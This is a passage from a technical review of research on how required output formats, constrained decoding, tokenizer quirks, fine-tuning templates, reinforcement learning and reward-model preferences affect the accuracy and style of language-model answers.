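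More generous limits can cause the same problem when the format is long. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026), the same pizza order takes 33 tokens in JSON and 7 as a short string of words, using Qwen's tokenizer. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 hard competition math problems and required an elaborate JSON object with fields for, among other things, restating the problem, listing the known values, planning, and checking each step. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 88.7% for free-form reasoning, and 49% of the JSON outputs hit the limit. With 8,192 tokens, only 2% hit the limit, and accuracy rose to 84.0%. Most of the 36-point gap therefore came from the token limit rather than from weaker reasoning.

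### Losses that remain after generous scoring

The dispute over whether answer formats harm reasoning largely began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which required structured answers with only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the final answer. Later researchers cite it for finding that such requirements lower accuracy. *The Format Tax*, by Lee and colleagues, took more care to separate this effect from scoring errors.

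For GPQA Diamond and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, Lee and colleagues first looked for the answer in the required structure and, if that failed, searched the whole output. The answers are single letters, so they are easy to find. For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, they also began with a program, but it missed correct answers more often when the model had to use a format. For instance, it rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the reference answer was "3,5,7". When they replaced the program with a language-model judge, the average loss on MATH-500 fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent format tax on these problems was scoring error.

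Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on three reasoning benchmarks. They compared free-form answers with answers in four formats, each with constrained decoding on and off, for a total of 144 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 76 of them, and the formatted answers scored lower in 72 of those. If format had no effect, chance would produce about seven significant results, with gains as common as losses.

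The losses were clearest on MATH-500, where 40 of 48 comparisons showed a significant loss. On ZebraLogic, 26 did. Most GPQA Diamond results were not significant, but that benchmark has only 198 questions, so moderate losses are harder to detect.

Lee and colleagues asked models to complete writing tasks in LaTeX and had GPT-5.2 judge the quality. Because a judge might penalize the markup, they also removed it and had the remaining prose judged. Qwen3-32B's LaTeX answers scored 6.8 points below its free-form answers with the markup left in and 7.8 points below with it removed, so the judge rated the text itself as worse.

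Fan's results for GPT-4o-mini also rule out truncation. On the same competition problems as before, the model scored 62.3% with a short instruction to think step by step. It scored 53.7% when asked for all the sections of the elaborate JSON object in ordinary prose, and 34.3% when asked for the JSON object itself. All the answers were readable, none of the JSON outputs hit the token limit, and a larger limit barely helped. The score fell about 9 points with the longer instructions and about 19 more with the JSON.

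Simple JSON did much less harm. With only a reasoning field and an answer field, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3%, almost the same as the 59.0% it scored with free-form reasoning in that experiment. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when the JSON had only an answer field, which left no room to work out the problem. The number and purpose of the fields evidently matter more than the JSON syntax.

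### The request and the enforcement

A required format can affect a model through the prompt, which asks for the format, and through constrained decoding, when that is used to enforce it. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same, including its format description and examples, and switched only the enforcement on or off.

Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared when the prompt merely asked for the format. In the other three, it appeared only with enforcement.

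These averages hide some large losses from enforcement. Averaged over several prompts, requesting JSON on MATH-500 lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 6.8 points without enforcement and 12.7 points with it. For SmolLM3-3B, the losses were 11.9 and 22.8 points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* draws the opposite conclusion in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", based on the three-model comparison described earlier, in which Llama-3.1-8B lost the most.

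*Constrained Decoding*, meanwhile, backs its claim that enforcement is harmless under certain conditions with a proof. Suppose that the model has finished its reasoning and that the grammar allows the correct answer, which is some sequence of T tokens. Dividing each token's probability by Z, the total for all allowed tokens at that step, gives the whole correct answer the probability

p′(answer) = p(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

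No Z can be greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can only rise or stay the same.

The proof is sound, but it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. Take a model with these invented probabilities:

- 60% for the correct answer inside a code fence,
- 10% for the correct answer as bare JSON,
- 30% for a wrong answer as bare JSON.

A strict program that accepts only bare JSON would give this model 10%, while a lenient judge would give it 70%. If a grammar blocks the code fence, only the two kinds of bare JSON are left, and the model is right in 10 of every 40 cases. Both scores are then 25%, so enforcement has raised the strict score and lowered the lenient one. Studies that score differently can therefore disagree about whether enforcement helps, even when the model behaves the same way in each.

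The proof also assumes that the grammar constrains only the answer. If the model has to write its reasoning inside a JSON field, for instance, the grammar covers the reasoning too and can change it. *Constrained Decoding* acknowledges that the proof guarantees nothing in that case.

Enforcing a format can help when both conditions hold. In one task, Qwen3.5-2B had to join the last letters of four names. It reasoned freely, and another model then extracted the answer. Requiring the extracted answer to consist of exactly four letters raised accuracy from 62.9% to 68.7%. Most of the gains of this kind in *Constrained Decoding* came from ruling out impossible answers, which requires knowing in advance what a possible answer looks like.

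### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If producing a format interferes with reasoning, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tried this with two calls to the same model. The first asked for an answer without mentioning a format, and the second asked the model to put that answer into the required format.

Compared with doing everything in one call, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format, and lowered it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points. It also helped with writing, where Qwen3-32B's loss with LaTeX shrank from 6.8 points to 0.5.

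Letting models reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points, a larger but less reliable gain. It made 11 of the 72 combinations significantly worse and did not fix the losses in writing.

Lee and colleagues suggest that formats do harm mainly by changing how much reasoning a model writes. In about 110,000 paired answers, 71% of the structured ones were shorter than the free-form versions. Correct answers became wrong most often when the format made the output much shorter or much longer, and least often when the length hardly changed. In the scratchpads, by contrast, the amount of reasoning depended mostly on the question, and less than 3% of the sentences were about the format.

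This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. The models also gave only one randomly sampled answer per question in each format, and some answers would have changed if the researchers had asked again.

The second call may also do more than change the format. On GPQA Diamond, five of the six open-weight models did better with two calls than with free-form answers alone, by up to 8 points. Perfect reformatting would only have matched the free-form score. The second call may have corrected some mistakes, or clearly stated an answer that was hard to find in the first response. If it did the latter, scoring again explains part of the recovery.

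Other experiments also support letting a model reason before it formats its answer. When Fan told models to solve the problem first and then write the JSON in the same response, Haiku 4.5 recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini 87%. In *Constrained Decoding*, Qwen3.5-9B scored 91.6% on the last-letter task when it reasoned freely before a second step produced the JSON. It scored 77.0% when it had to reason inside the JSON, though that score varied widely between prompts. Qwen3-8B did better with everything inside the JSON (78.4%) than with separate steps (73.5%), so the method still needs testing on the model in question. Using two calls also roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a delay.

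### Why newer closed models lose less

The three newer closed models in Lee and colleagues' study did slightly better on average when the prompt only asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points over its free-form answers, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. The gains came largely from the logic puzzles, where a template with a reasoning field may have led the models to work through the clues more systematically.

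Nobody outside the companies knows why a required format harms these models less. Lee and colleagues mention training on structured output, other post-training, and scale as possible reasons, but they cannot test these on closed models.

GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy held up only when the format was optional or was JSON. On MATH-500, enforced JSON raised its accuracy by 2.2 points, while enforced LaTeX lowered it by 28.7 points and enforced XML by 59.4. Its outputs became much shorter, and it sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in place of the answer. Such an output is valid XML but contains no solution. GPT-5 nano, the older model, scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and enforcement, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other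 grammars, but this is a guess.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did well here but lost 36 points in Fan's study, which may be explained by the studies' different formats and token limits. Lee and colleagues required only a reasoning field and an answer field, and allowed 8,192 tokens. With that same limit, Fan's much longer JSON object lowered Haiku's score by 4.7 points.

Stronger models may still lose some accuracy on problems that are hard for them. On 133 competition math problems, Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% with free-form reasoning and 91.0% with the elaborate JSON object. The net difference is seven problems, which could be due to chance. With extended thinking, the JSON score rose to 94.7%.

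Results for closed models can also change without notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the elaborate JSON object in one of Fan's experiments, but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated it later. Its scores in the other formats stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the company was serving the model. A model's resistance to a format may therefore disappear while its name stays the same, but if Fan is wrong about the cause, the claim that Sonnet handles the format without loss is in doubt.

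A required format can change a model's answers even when no answer is right or wrong. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared open-ended choices in plain chat and in JSON. When asked to pick a word, the models together chose 52 different words in chat and 36 in JSON, and the share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%. Scoring errors can't have caused this, because the task had no correct answer. The effect varied among newer closed models. By the study's measure of how unusual an answer is, GPT-5.6 Sol became much more conventional in JSON, while Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers were already mostly conventional in chat, barely changed.

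### What a program needs from an answer

Lower scores under a required format come from both scoring problems and worse reasoning, in proportions that depend on the model and the test. Phi-4's accuracy with JSON was near zero almost entirely because it failed to produce readable output. For the open-weight models in *The Format Tax*, generous scoring removed about a third of the loss on competition math, and most of the remaining loss looks like worse reasoning. For several newer closed models, a simple format causes little loss of either kind.

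A person reading a model's answers in a chat window can ignore a stray code fence. If another program has to use the answer, an unreadable output is a failure even when the model has solved the problem. Lee and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B illustrate the trade-off. When the prompt only asked for a format, 76.4% of outputs were valid and 61.3% contained the right answer. With enforcement, 98.9% were valid and 59.1% contained the right answer. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be valid, enforcement would raise the share of outputs that were both valid and right from about 47% to 58%, which would be well worth the 2.2-point loss in accuracy.

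The result can be different for very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple tasks such as two-step arithmetic. Enforcing a JSON format with only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share with the right answer from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share that a program could use successfully hardly changed (12.0% to 11.0%), while the share that was valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

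A program can detect malformed output and ask again, but a wrong answer in a valid object passes the same check. Ray also had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid JSON with or without enforcement, but 91.5% were correct without it and only 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors with enforcement were wrong durations. For one 30-minute meeting, the model produced an entry with the right person, date, time and topic but a length of 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted.

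## How does pre-training make some tokens work better than others?

Some tokens are far more common in pre-training data than others, and Hamilton and Mimno argue that constrained decoding can lower accuracy by ruling out the most common ones. They found large differences between output formats, but the way tokenizers handle numbers casts doubt on part of their explanation.

### Five ways to give a rating

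Hamilton and Mimno drew 1,000 problems from each of four benchmarks. Two are about how similar two texts are, one is about whether two questions on Quora are duplicates, and one is about whether a chat contains toxic language. In each prompt, they gave the model two strings and asked how much it agreed with a statement such as "These strings are similar."

A grammar restricted the answer to one of five formats: an integer, a real number between 0 and 1, a percentage, a binary value such as "True" or "False", or a five-point scale from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". Each format appeared in digits and in words, with and without a newline before the answer, and with and without a leading space. Testing these 40 combinations on eight models and 4,000 problems produced 1.28 million answers.

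They compared the models' answers with human labels using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both put the problems in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. These are the results without an added newline or space:

| Model | Integer | Real number | Percentage | Binary | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.160 | 0.420 | 0.046 | 0.199 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.151 | 0.492 | 0.077 | 0.306 | 0.311 |
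| Gemma 2 9B | 0.181 | 0.537 | 0.346 | 0.118 | 0.138 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.155 | 0.476 | 0.110 | 0.095 | −0.006 |
| Phi 3 3B | 0.436 | 0.505 | 0.422 | 0.402 | 0.453 |
| Phi 3 14B | 0.362 | 0.412 | 0.376 | 0.335 | 0.413 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.331 | 0.568 | 0.372 | 0.344 | 0.466 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.429 | 0.609 | 0.659 | 0.472 | 0.581 |

In Hamilton and Mimno's table, real numbers were the safest choice, since no model did badly with them. They were not the best choice for every model, although Hamilton and Mimno conclude that they were. Qwen 2.5 72B did better with percentages, and Phi 3 14B did equally well with the five-point scale.

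Part of the advantage of two-decimal numbers over binary answers may come from their finer scale rather than their tokens. A binary answer sorts problems into two groups, so it cannot reproduce a finely graded human ranking. But scale cannot be the full explanation, because percentages are as fine-grained as two-decimal numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B's percentages had almost no relationship to the human labels.

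Hamilton and Mimno report that including a leading space in the answer tokens improved performance by 5–10%. A newline before the answer also helped the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and with the newline in place, adding a space made no reliable difference. The space had little effect on the Phi models, which did slightly worse with the newline.

### The case for common tokens

Hamilton and Mimno trace this effect to "twins", their term for pairs of tokens that differ only in a leading space. Twins make up 22–32% of the tokens in the Phi, Llama and Qwen vocabularies and 40% in Gemma's.

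Llama 3.1 gives twins related embeddings, but not the nearly identical ones they should have if the model treated them as the same word. Hamilton and Mimno measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Twins averaged 0.369 in the 8B model and 0.386 in the 70B model, compared with 0.016 and 0.008 for random pairs.

The proposed explanation is that more common tokens get more training, which gives them better representations and makes answers that use them more accurate. The models' real training data was unavailable, so Hamilton and Mimno ran the four tokenizers on 16 GB of Dolma, an open collection of training text. With the Llama, Gemma and Qwen tokenizers, leading-space tokens were 2.5 to 2.7 times as common as their twins without the space. With Phi's, they were only 1.66 times as common, which fits Phi's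 weak response to the space.

However, Phi is only one of four families, and it differs from the others in more than this ratio. Its training data included a large share of synthetic text, so Dolma is probably a poorer stand-in for that data than for the other families' data. A causal test would have to change how often a token appears in training and check whether accuracy changes too.

### Llama's digits have no twins

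Llama 3.1 8B's rating of "train" and "underground" also fits the explanation badly. The model rated the pair 3 with bare digits and 5 with a leading space, which Hamilton and Mimno present as a choice between two sets of tokens.

Llama 3.1 has no tokens that combine a leading space with a digit. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of multiple-choice tests, notes that a space followed by a digit becomes two tokens, the space and the ordinary digit. *IGC* (2025), which adds a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B, found that the model's tokens for groups of digits contain only digits.

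The two grammars therefore probably lead to these two choices:

- bare digits: the digit *d* with the highest p(*d* | prompt)
- digits after a space: the digit *d* with the highest p(*d* | prompt, space)

The five candidate tokens are the same in both cases, but the text before them now ends in a space. Any change in the preceding text can shift a model's probabilities, so the example doesn't show that Llama learned one version of a digit better than another.

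The same objection applies to much of the main experiment. Qwen 2.5 also keeps the space before a number separate, as Desyatirikov (2026) notes in *Watermark Claims Under Test*. Half of the tested combinations used digits, so twins can directly explain the effect of the space only in the other half, where the answers were words such as "True" or "Seven". The reported effect is an average over both halves.

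A newline before the answer doesn't change the answer tokens, yet it helped Llama and Gemma more than the space did, and helped Qwen as much. This is another reason to look at the text before the answer. A chat model normally starts its reply in a particular way, and a grammar that forbids the usual whitespace forces an unusual start. If this explains the newline's effect, the preference may come from chat templates and later training as much as from pre-training.

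Some tokenizers still separate spaces from numbers. Desyatirikov inferred that in two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1, a space between two words takes no token of its own, while a space next to a number does. The evidence is the token counts that Anthropic reports, which don't show where one token ends and the next begins. *TokDrift* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and GPT-OSS have converged on similar rules for splitting text, including keeping short runs of digits apart from other characters. In such models, allowing whitespace before a number may still help, but not by giving access to a better digit token.

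### Letters do have twins

Option letters allow a cleaner test. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a leading space is token 423. Researchers often end a multiple-choice prompt with "Answer:" and count the most probable letter as the model's choice. Some add a space at the end of the prompt and compare the bare letters, while others omit it and compare the letters with leading spaces. The prompt and answer together look the same to a reader either way.

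*Mind the Gap* compared the two methods on 15 open models. On MMLU, all 15 scored higher with the leading-space letters, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the gain was significant for 13 of them. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had the top score with bare letters, 82.3% to Qwen 2.5 72B's 81.9%, but Qwen took the lead with leading-space letters, 83.2% to 82.6%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points.

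When the options had numbers instead of letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2% with both methods, as expected, because its tokenizer then produces the same tokens for both.

These results support using leading-space letters, but they don't show that bare letters are badly trained. The tokenizer normally merges a space and the letter after it into one token, so a model trained on its output is very rarely trained to predict a bare letter after a separate space.

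Showing the unusual sequence in the prompt did not eliminate the gap. With five solved examples that used the same tokens as the final answer, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% with bare letters and 65.8% with letters preceded by a space. When the model reasoned before answering, the gap shrank to half a point and was no longer significant. If answers are scored by next-token probability, the prompt should therefore not end with a space when the answer is a word or letter.

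### Undertrained, or just different?

Twin tokens could have different embeddings because the rarer one had too little training, or because people use the two in different ways. For example, "he" with a leading space is usually a pronoun, while "he" without one may be part of "breathe".

Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, trained small models to measure both effects. In one experiment, they gave every token an exact duplicate and picked one of the two at random each time the token occurred. Because this split each token's training between two copies, the model needed roughly 17% more data to predict text equally well, and its predictions worsened most for rare tokens.

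The model nevertheless learned that the copies were equivalent. The two copies of a token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and frequent tokens had a higher one. After fine-tuning on a set of language tasks with only one copy of each token, the model scored 71% whether it was tested with that copy or the other.

Natural twins were much less alike, with an average similarity of about 0.4. Much of this difference seems to be useful information, not just a failure of training, because merging twins made predictions worse. When Schäfer and colleagues merged tokens that differed only in a space, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.80 to 22.14. Adding a single learned signal that marked which form had occurred brought it down to 21.92, close to the original.

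Llama's similarities of 0.37 and 0.39 are close to the figure for these natural twins, so they are weak evidence of poor training. Schäfer and colleagues mostly used models with about 100 million parameters, and a much larger model might behave differently. Undertraining is still plausible for rare words, but less so for "True", single letters and digits, which are presumably common in any large body of text.

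### When a label disappears into another token

Punctuation can replace a label's usual token with a different one. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A" never appears among the options, even though the model has to answer with it.

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues studied this in seven open models that answer questions about images (*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, 2025). They used five datasets and 48 formats, made by combining four sets of labels, four kinds of punctuation and three ways to separate the options. They also rotated the order of the options so that a model's bias toward one position could not explain the results.

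The table compares formats that lack the bare token for at least one label with formats that keep every label intact. The similarity is between the embeddings of the bare label and the fused token, such as "A" and "(A":

| Model | Cosine similarity | Change in accuracy without the bare label |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.03 | −43.4 points |
| LLaVA-OV | 0.27 | −30.6 points |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.26 | −18.3 points |
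| Phi-3.5 | 0.01 | −5.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.24 | +0.9 points |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | +4.2 points |

The seventh model, Gemma-3, kept every label as a separate token in all 48 formats, and its accuracy varied least.

A benchmark's default format can trigger the problem. A-OKVQA, one of the five datasets, labels its options "(a)", "(b)" and so on. When Rosenthal and colleagues replaced this format with the one that had worked best for each model on another dataset, accuracy on A-OKVQA rose by 65 points for LLaVA-1.5, 48 for LLaVA-OV and 41 for Qwen2-VL. It changed by less than one point for Gemma-3, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL. Anyone who ran the benchmark in its default format would have badly underestimated the first three models.

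Some of these losses may not have been wrong choices. Scoring required an exact match, so "(A" counted as wrong when the answer was "A". Rosenthal and colleagues consider such failures a minor factor, but the two models that lost the most, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OV, also most often gave something other than a valid label.

The tokenizer cannot be the whole explanation either. Fused and bare labels are about as similar to each other in Qwen2-VL as in its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, yet only the older model lost accuracy. The newer model evidently learned to connect the two forms during training.

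Rosenthal and colleagues also tested whether familiar labels work best. They gave Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL options labeled with the names of Greek letters, which are probably uncommon in multiple-choice questions. All the labels were single tokens. Average accuracy on one dataset was 80.1% with lowercase letters, 76.7% with Greek names, 75.5% with numbers and 74.3% with Roman numerals. Greek names beat numbers and Roman numerals only slightly, but they should have done worse than both if more exposure simply meant better results.

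A better predictor was how decisively the model picked out one label while answering. This was measured as the gap in attention between the top two labels in the model's *attention heads*, the components that let it draw on earlier tokens. Label sets with a wider gap had higher accuracy, with correlations of about 0.93 on two datasets. But each correlation is based on only four or five label sets, and neither shows what causes the wider gap.

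Newer commercial models are less sensitive to format but still affected by it. GPT-5.2 nano and GPT-5.2 mini each varied by 4.2 points across the 48 formats on the one dataset used to test them.

### Changing only the tokenizer

Existing models differ in their data and training as well as their tokenizers. To isolate the tokenizer, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models of about one billion parameters with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, but different tokenizers. They then altered simple questions with typos, unusual characters, missing accents and other changes, and measured

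relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions.

The clearest result is for decorative Unicode text, such as letters in circles, where models lost about half of their accuracy (an average drop of 0.53). The model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 0.11, because that tokenizer converts decorative characters to plain ones before the model processes them. This conversion also means that the model cannot write such characters.

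Another tokenizer, TokenMonster, represents "hello" the same way with and without a leading space. The model that used it had the smallest average drop, at 0.17, while the others ranged from 0.22 to 0.27. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this consistency is the reason, but call this speculation. TokenMonster also differs from the other tokenizers in other ways, and models using three of those tokenizers handled English spelling and grammar errors better. The TokenMonster model was also less accurate on the original questions, so it had less accuracy to lose. The experiment shows that tokenizers can cause differences in robustness, but not that representing words consistently makes a model robust.

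Arithmetic is another way to separate tokenization from familiarity. *Tokenization counts* (2024) studied arithmetic in models whose tokenizer groups digits in threes. 8302080 is split from left to right into 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas changes the groups to 8, 302 and 080, which line up with thousands and millions, and this improved accuracy.

Large numbers are also usually written with commas, so the models might have seen that format more often in training. To test this, the researchers replaced the commas with other characters, as in "8#302#080", a format that must be very rare in training data. The choice of character made little difference, so the way the digits were grouped mattered more than how familiar the number looked.

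### Why JSON beats XML

Familiarity is also the usual explanation for preferences among larger formats. *Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 15 open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and several from the Qwen3 family, could turn descriptions into structured data. A program described each item in neutral terms, for instance by stating that a certain value exists "under the path root/users/id", so that the description wouldn't hint at a format. The model then had to write the data as JSON or XML, and another program compared the result with the original.

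All of the 15 models except Qwen3-8B did better with JSON than with XML. The penalty for using XML was 10.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 21.7% for Minimax-M1-80k.

Zhao and colleagues think that pre-training on large amounts of code biases models toward JSON. This hypothesis is reasonable, but XML also appears in a lot of code, and they did not examine any training data or train a model to test the hypothesis.

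XML is also harder to write correctly than JSON. It repeats each element's name in a closing tag, so the model has more to write and more chances to make a mistake, and a single syntax error could reduce an answer's score to zero. XML also lacks JSON's built-in notation for lists, so the model has to choose a convention, which the scoring program may misinterpret.

Results for tables cast doubt on the idea that models simply work best with the formats they saw most often in pre-training. HTML is the standard language of web pages, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 34.2% lower when it wrote tables in HTML than in Markdown. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B did slightly better with HTML. Developers often strip HTML markup from web pages before training, so its frequency on the web may not reflect how much of it a model saw.

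A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different proportions of JSON and XML. Researchers would have to compare the models before training them to call tools, because developers commonly use JSON for that training, which could itself create a preference for JSON.

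## How do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change format preferences?

It is easier to see how reinforcement learning changes the formats a model uses when we know exactly which formats were in its earlier training data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) made this possible in *Echo Chamber* by pre-training small models from scratch on mixtures of math data they chose.

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Most learned from general mathematical text plus some combination of three collections of solved problems:

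- *TinyGSM* has 12.3 million solutions, each written as a Python function with the same name.
- *OpenMathInstruct1* has 1.8 million solutions, with Python code between special tags.
- *OpenMathInstruct2* has 14 million solutions in ordinary prose.

Suppose someone has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more. A solution in the TinyGSM format would look roughly like this:

```
def simple_math_problem():
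    result = 18 / 2 + 20
    return result
```

A solution in the OpenMathInstruct2 format would explain that half of 18 is 9, and that 9 + 20 = 29.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and incorrect answers earned 0, whatever their format. Even so, within the first pass through the questions, the 150-million-parameter model that had learned from all three collections began writing almost nothing but TinyGSM functions. Accuracy also rose fastest during that pass.

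### How one format takes over

A reward for correct answers can indirectly make a more accurate format become more common than the alternative, even if it starts out rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes code 30% of the time and prose 70% of the time, and that 40% of its code answers and 20% of its prose answers are correct. Code then makes up 12 of every 26 correct answers, or 46%. If training makes the model write code 46% of the time, code's share of the correct answers rises to 63% in the next round, and it keeps rising if later rounds work the same way.

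This simple account predicts that the format with the highest accuracy at the start always wins. In *Echo Chamber*, it often did not:

| Parameters | Collections of solved problems | Winning format | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three | TinyGSM | Yes |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | TinyGSM | Yes |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | OpenMathInstruct1 | No |
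| 1 billion | All three | Prose | No |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | Prose | No |

In the second row, the model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and only 28% in the TinyGSM format, so the format that is most common at the start doesn't always become dominant either. The third row differs only in how often OpenMathInstruct1 appeared in the pre-training data. That model started with a similar mix of formats, but the less accurate format became dominant. Its final accuracy was lower than that of the model in the second row, and it declined near the end of training.

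The larger models switched to prose and finished with higher accuracy than the small models, so their switch was not a failure in the same sense. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to solve problems in words, while small ones rely on simple, predictable code. A format's potential for improvement may therefore matter more than its initial accuracy, though the experiment did not test this directly.

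Developers often add a *KL penalty* to hold a model near its starting point. KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and training then maximizes

reward − β × KL divergence.

With a weak penalty (β = 0.001), the small model trained on all three collections came to answer only in the TinyGSM format. With β = 0.01, most answers still used that format but some remained in prose, and accuracy on a single attempt was about the same. The stronger penalty also prevented a small loss of variety. Without it, the share of questions that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell toward the end of training. Removing the penalty entirely gave results similar to those with β = 0.001.

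The training algorithm also affects which format the model prefers. These results come from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. With GRPO, another such method, the TinyGSM format became dominant even at β = 0.01. Expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the original model on correct answers, shifted the model only mildly toward one format and produced lower accuracy than PPO.

Training also standardized details within the dominant format. A model previously trained only on TinyGSM gradually settled on one style of quotation mark for the text inside its functions. Python accepts either style, so the choice didn't directly affect the reward. Training can evidently strengthen a format habit without improving the answers.

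The three collections differ in more than format. Different models wrote the solutions, and calculating in code is a different method from reasoning in prose. *Echo Chamber* therefore shows that reinforcement learning can reduce a mixture of learned styles to one, but it does not show that markup alone determines which style remains.

### When the chat template has to match

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, can tie the skills it teaches to the format of the examples. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a large set of instructions and answers wrapped in a chat template. They then tested the same model with the template and with the bare instruction. For comparison, they also fine-tuned and tested a version with no template at all:

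| Test | Before fine-tuning | Template in training and test | Template in training only | No template in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 26.2% | 39.4% | 23.9% | 43.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 18.0% | 30.9% | 16.5% | 31.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.1% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 51.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.6% | 16.5% | 30.5% | 12.8% |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.9% | 8.5% |

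Fine-tuning with the template raised the math score by 13 points, but the gain disappeared when the template was missing at test time. The same happened on IFEval. A model trained and tested without a template did at least as well (last column), so the template itself was not the source of the improvement. The gains on these two tests depended on using the same format in training and testing.

The match made no difference on MMLU and seemed to hurt performance on HumanEval. The mismatched model solved about 23 more of the 164 programming problems than the matched one, a difference of 14 percentage points. Yun and colleagues suggest that these problems already contain enough structure, such as function headers, so a template adds only noise. But this doesn't explain why the model with no template in either stage did worst. Fine-tuning may instead have taught both matched models to reply as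 a chat assistant, while the test requires a direct continuation of the code. Removing the template may have brought back some of the original model's behavior.

Another result also fits poorly with the idea that performance depends on matching the training template. When Yun and colleagues chose at random from several chat templates, the model scored 43.9% on GSM8K and 53.4% on IFEval, well above its scores with the standard template. They say they varied the template at test time. If the model had trained with only one template, it did better with unfamiliar templates than with the familiar one. Variety in training may have helped, though, if it had trained with all of them.

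### What human raters and reward models favor

Unlike these two methods, preference training takes into account whether people like an answer's format. Human raters, or another language model, choose the better of two answers, and developers use many such choices to train a *reward model* that scores new answers. The language model being trained then learns to produce answers with high scores.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in about 50,000 comparisons by users of a public chatbot-ranking site, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Users also tended to choose answers with bold text and lists. This alone does not prove a bias, because longer and better-organized answers may also have better content.

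To isolate the format, Zhang and colleagues took answers with a certain feature, removed it and left everything else the same. They made 200 such pairs per feature and counted how often a judge chose the version with the feature. An unbiased judge would do so about 50% of the time:

| Judge | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% |
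| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Most of the judges strongly favored bold text, but they differed widely on lists. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, had a smaller bias toward bold text than FsfairX but a larger one toward lists.

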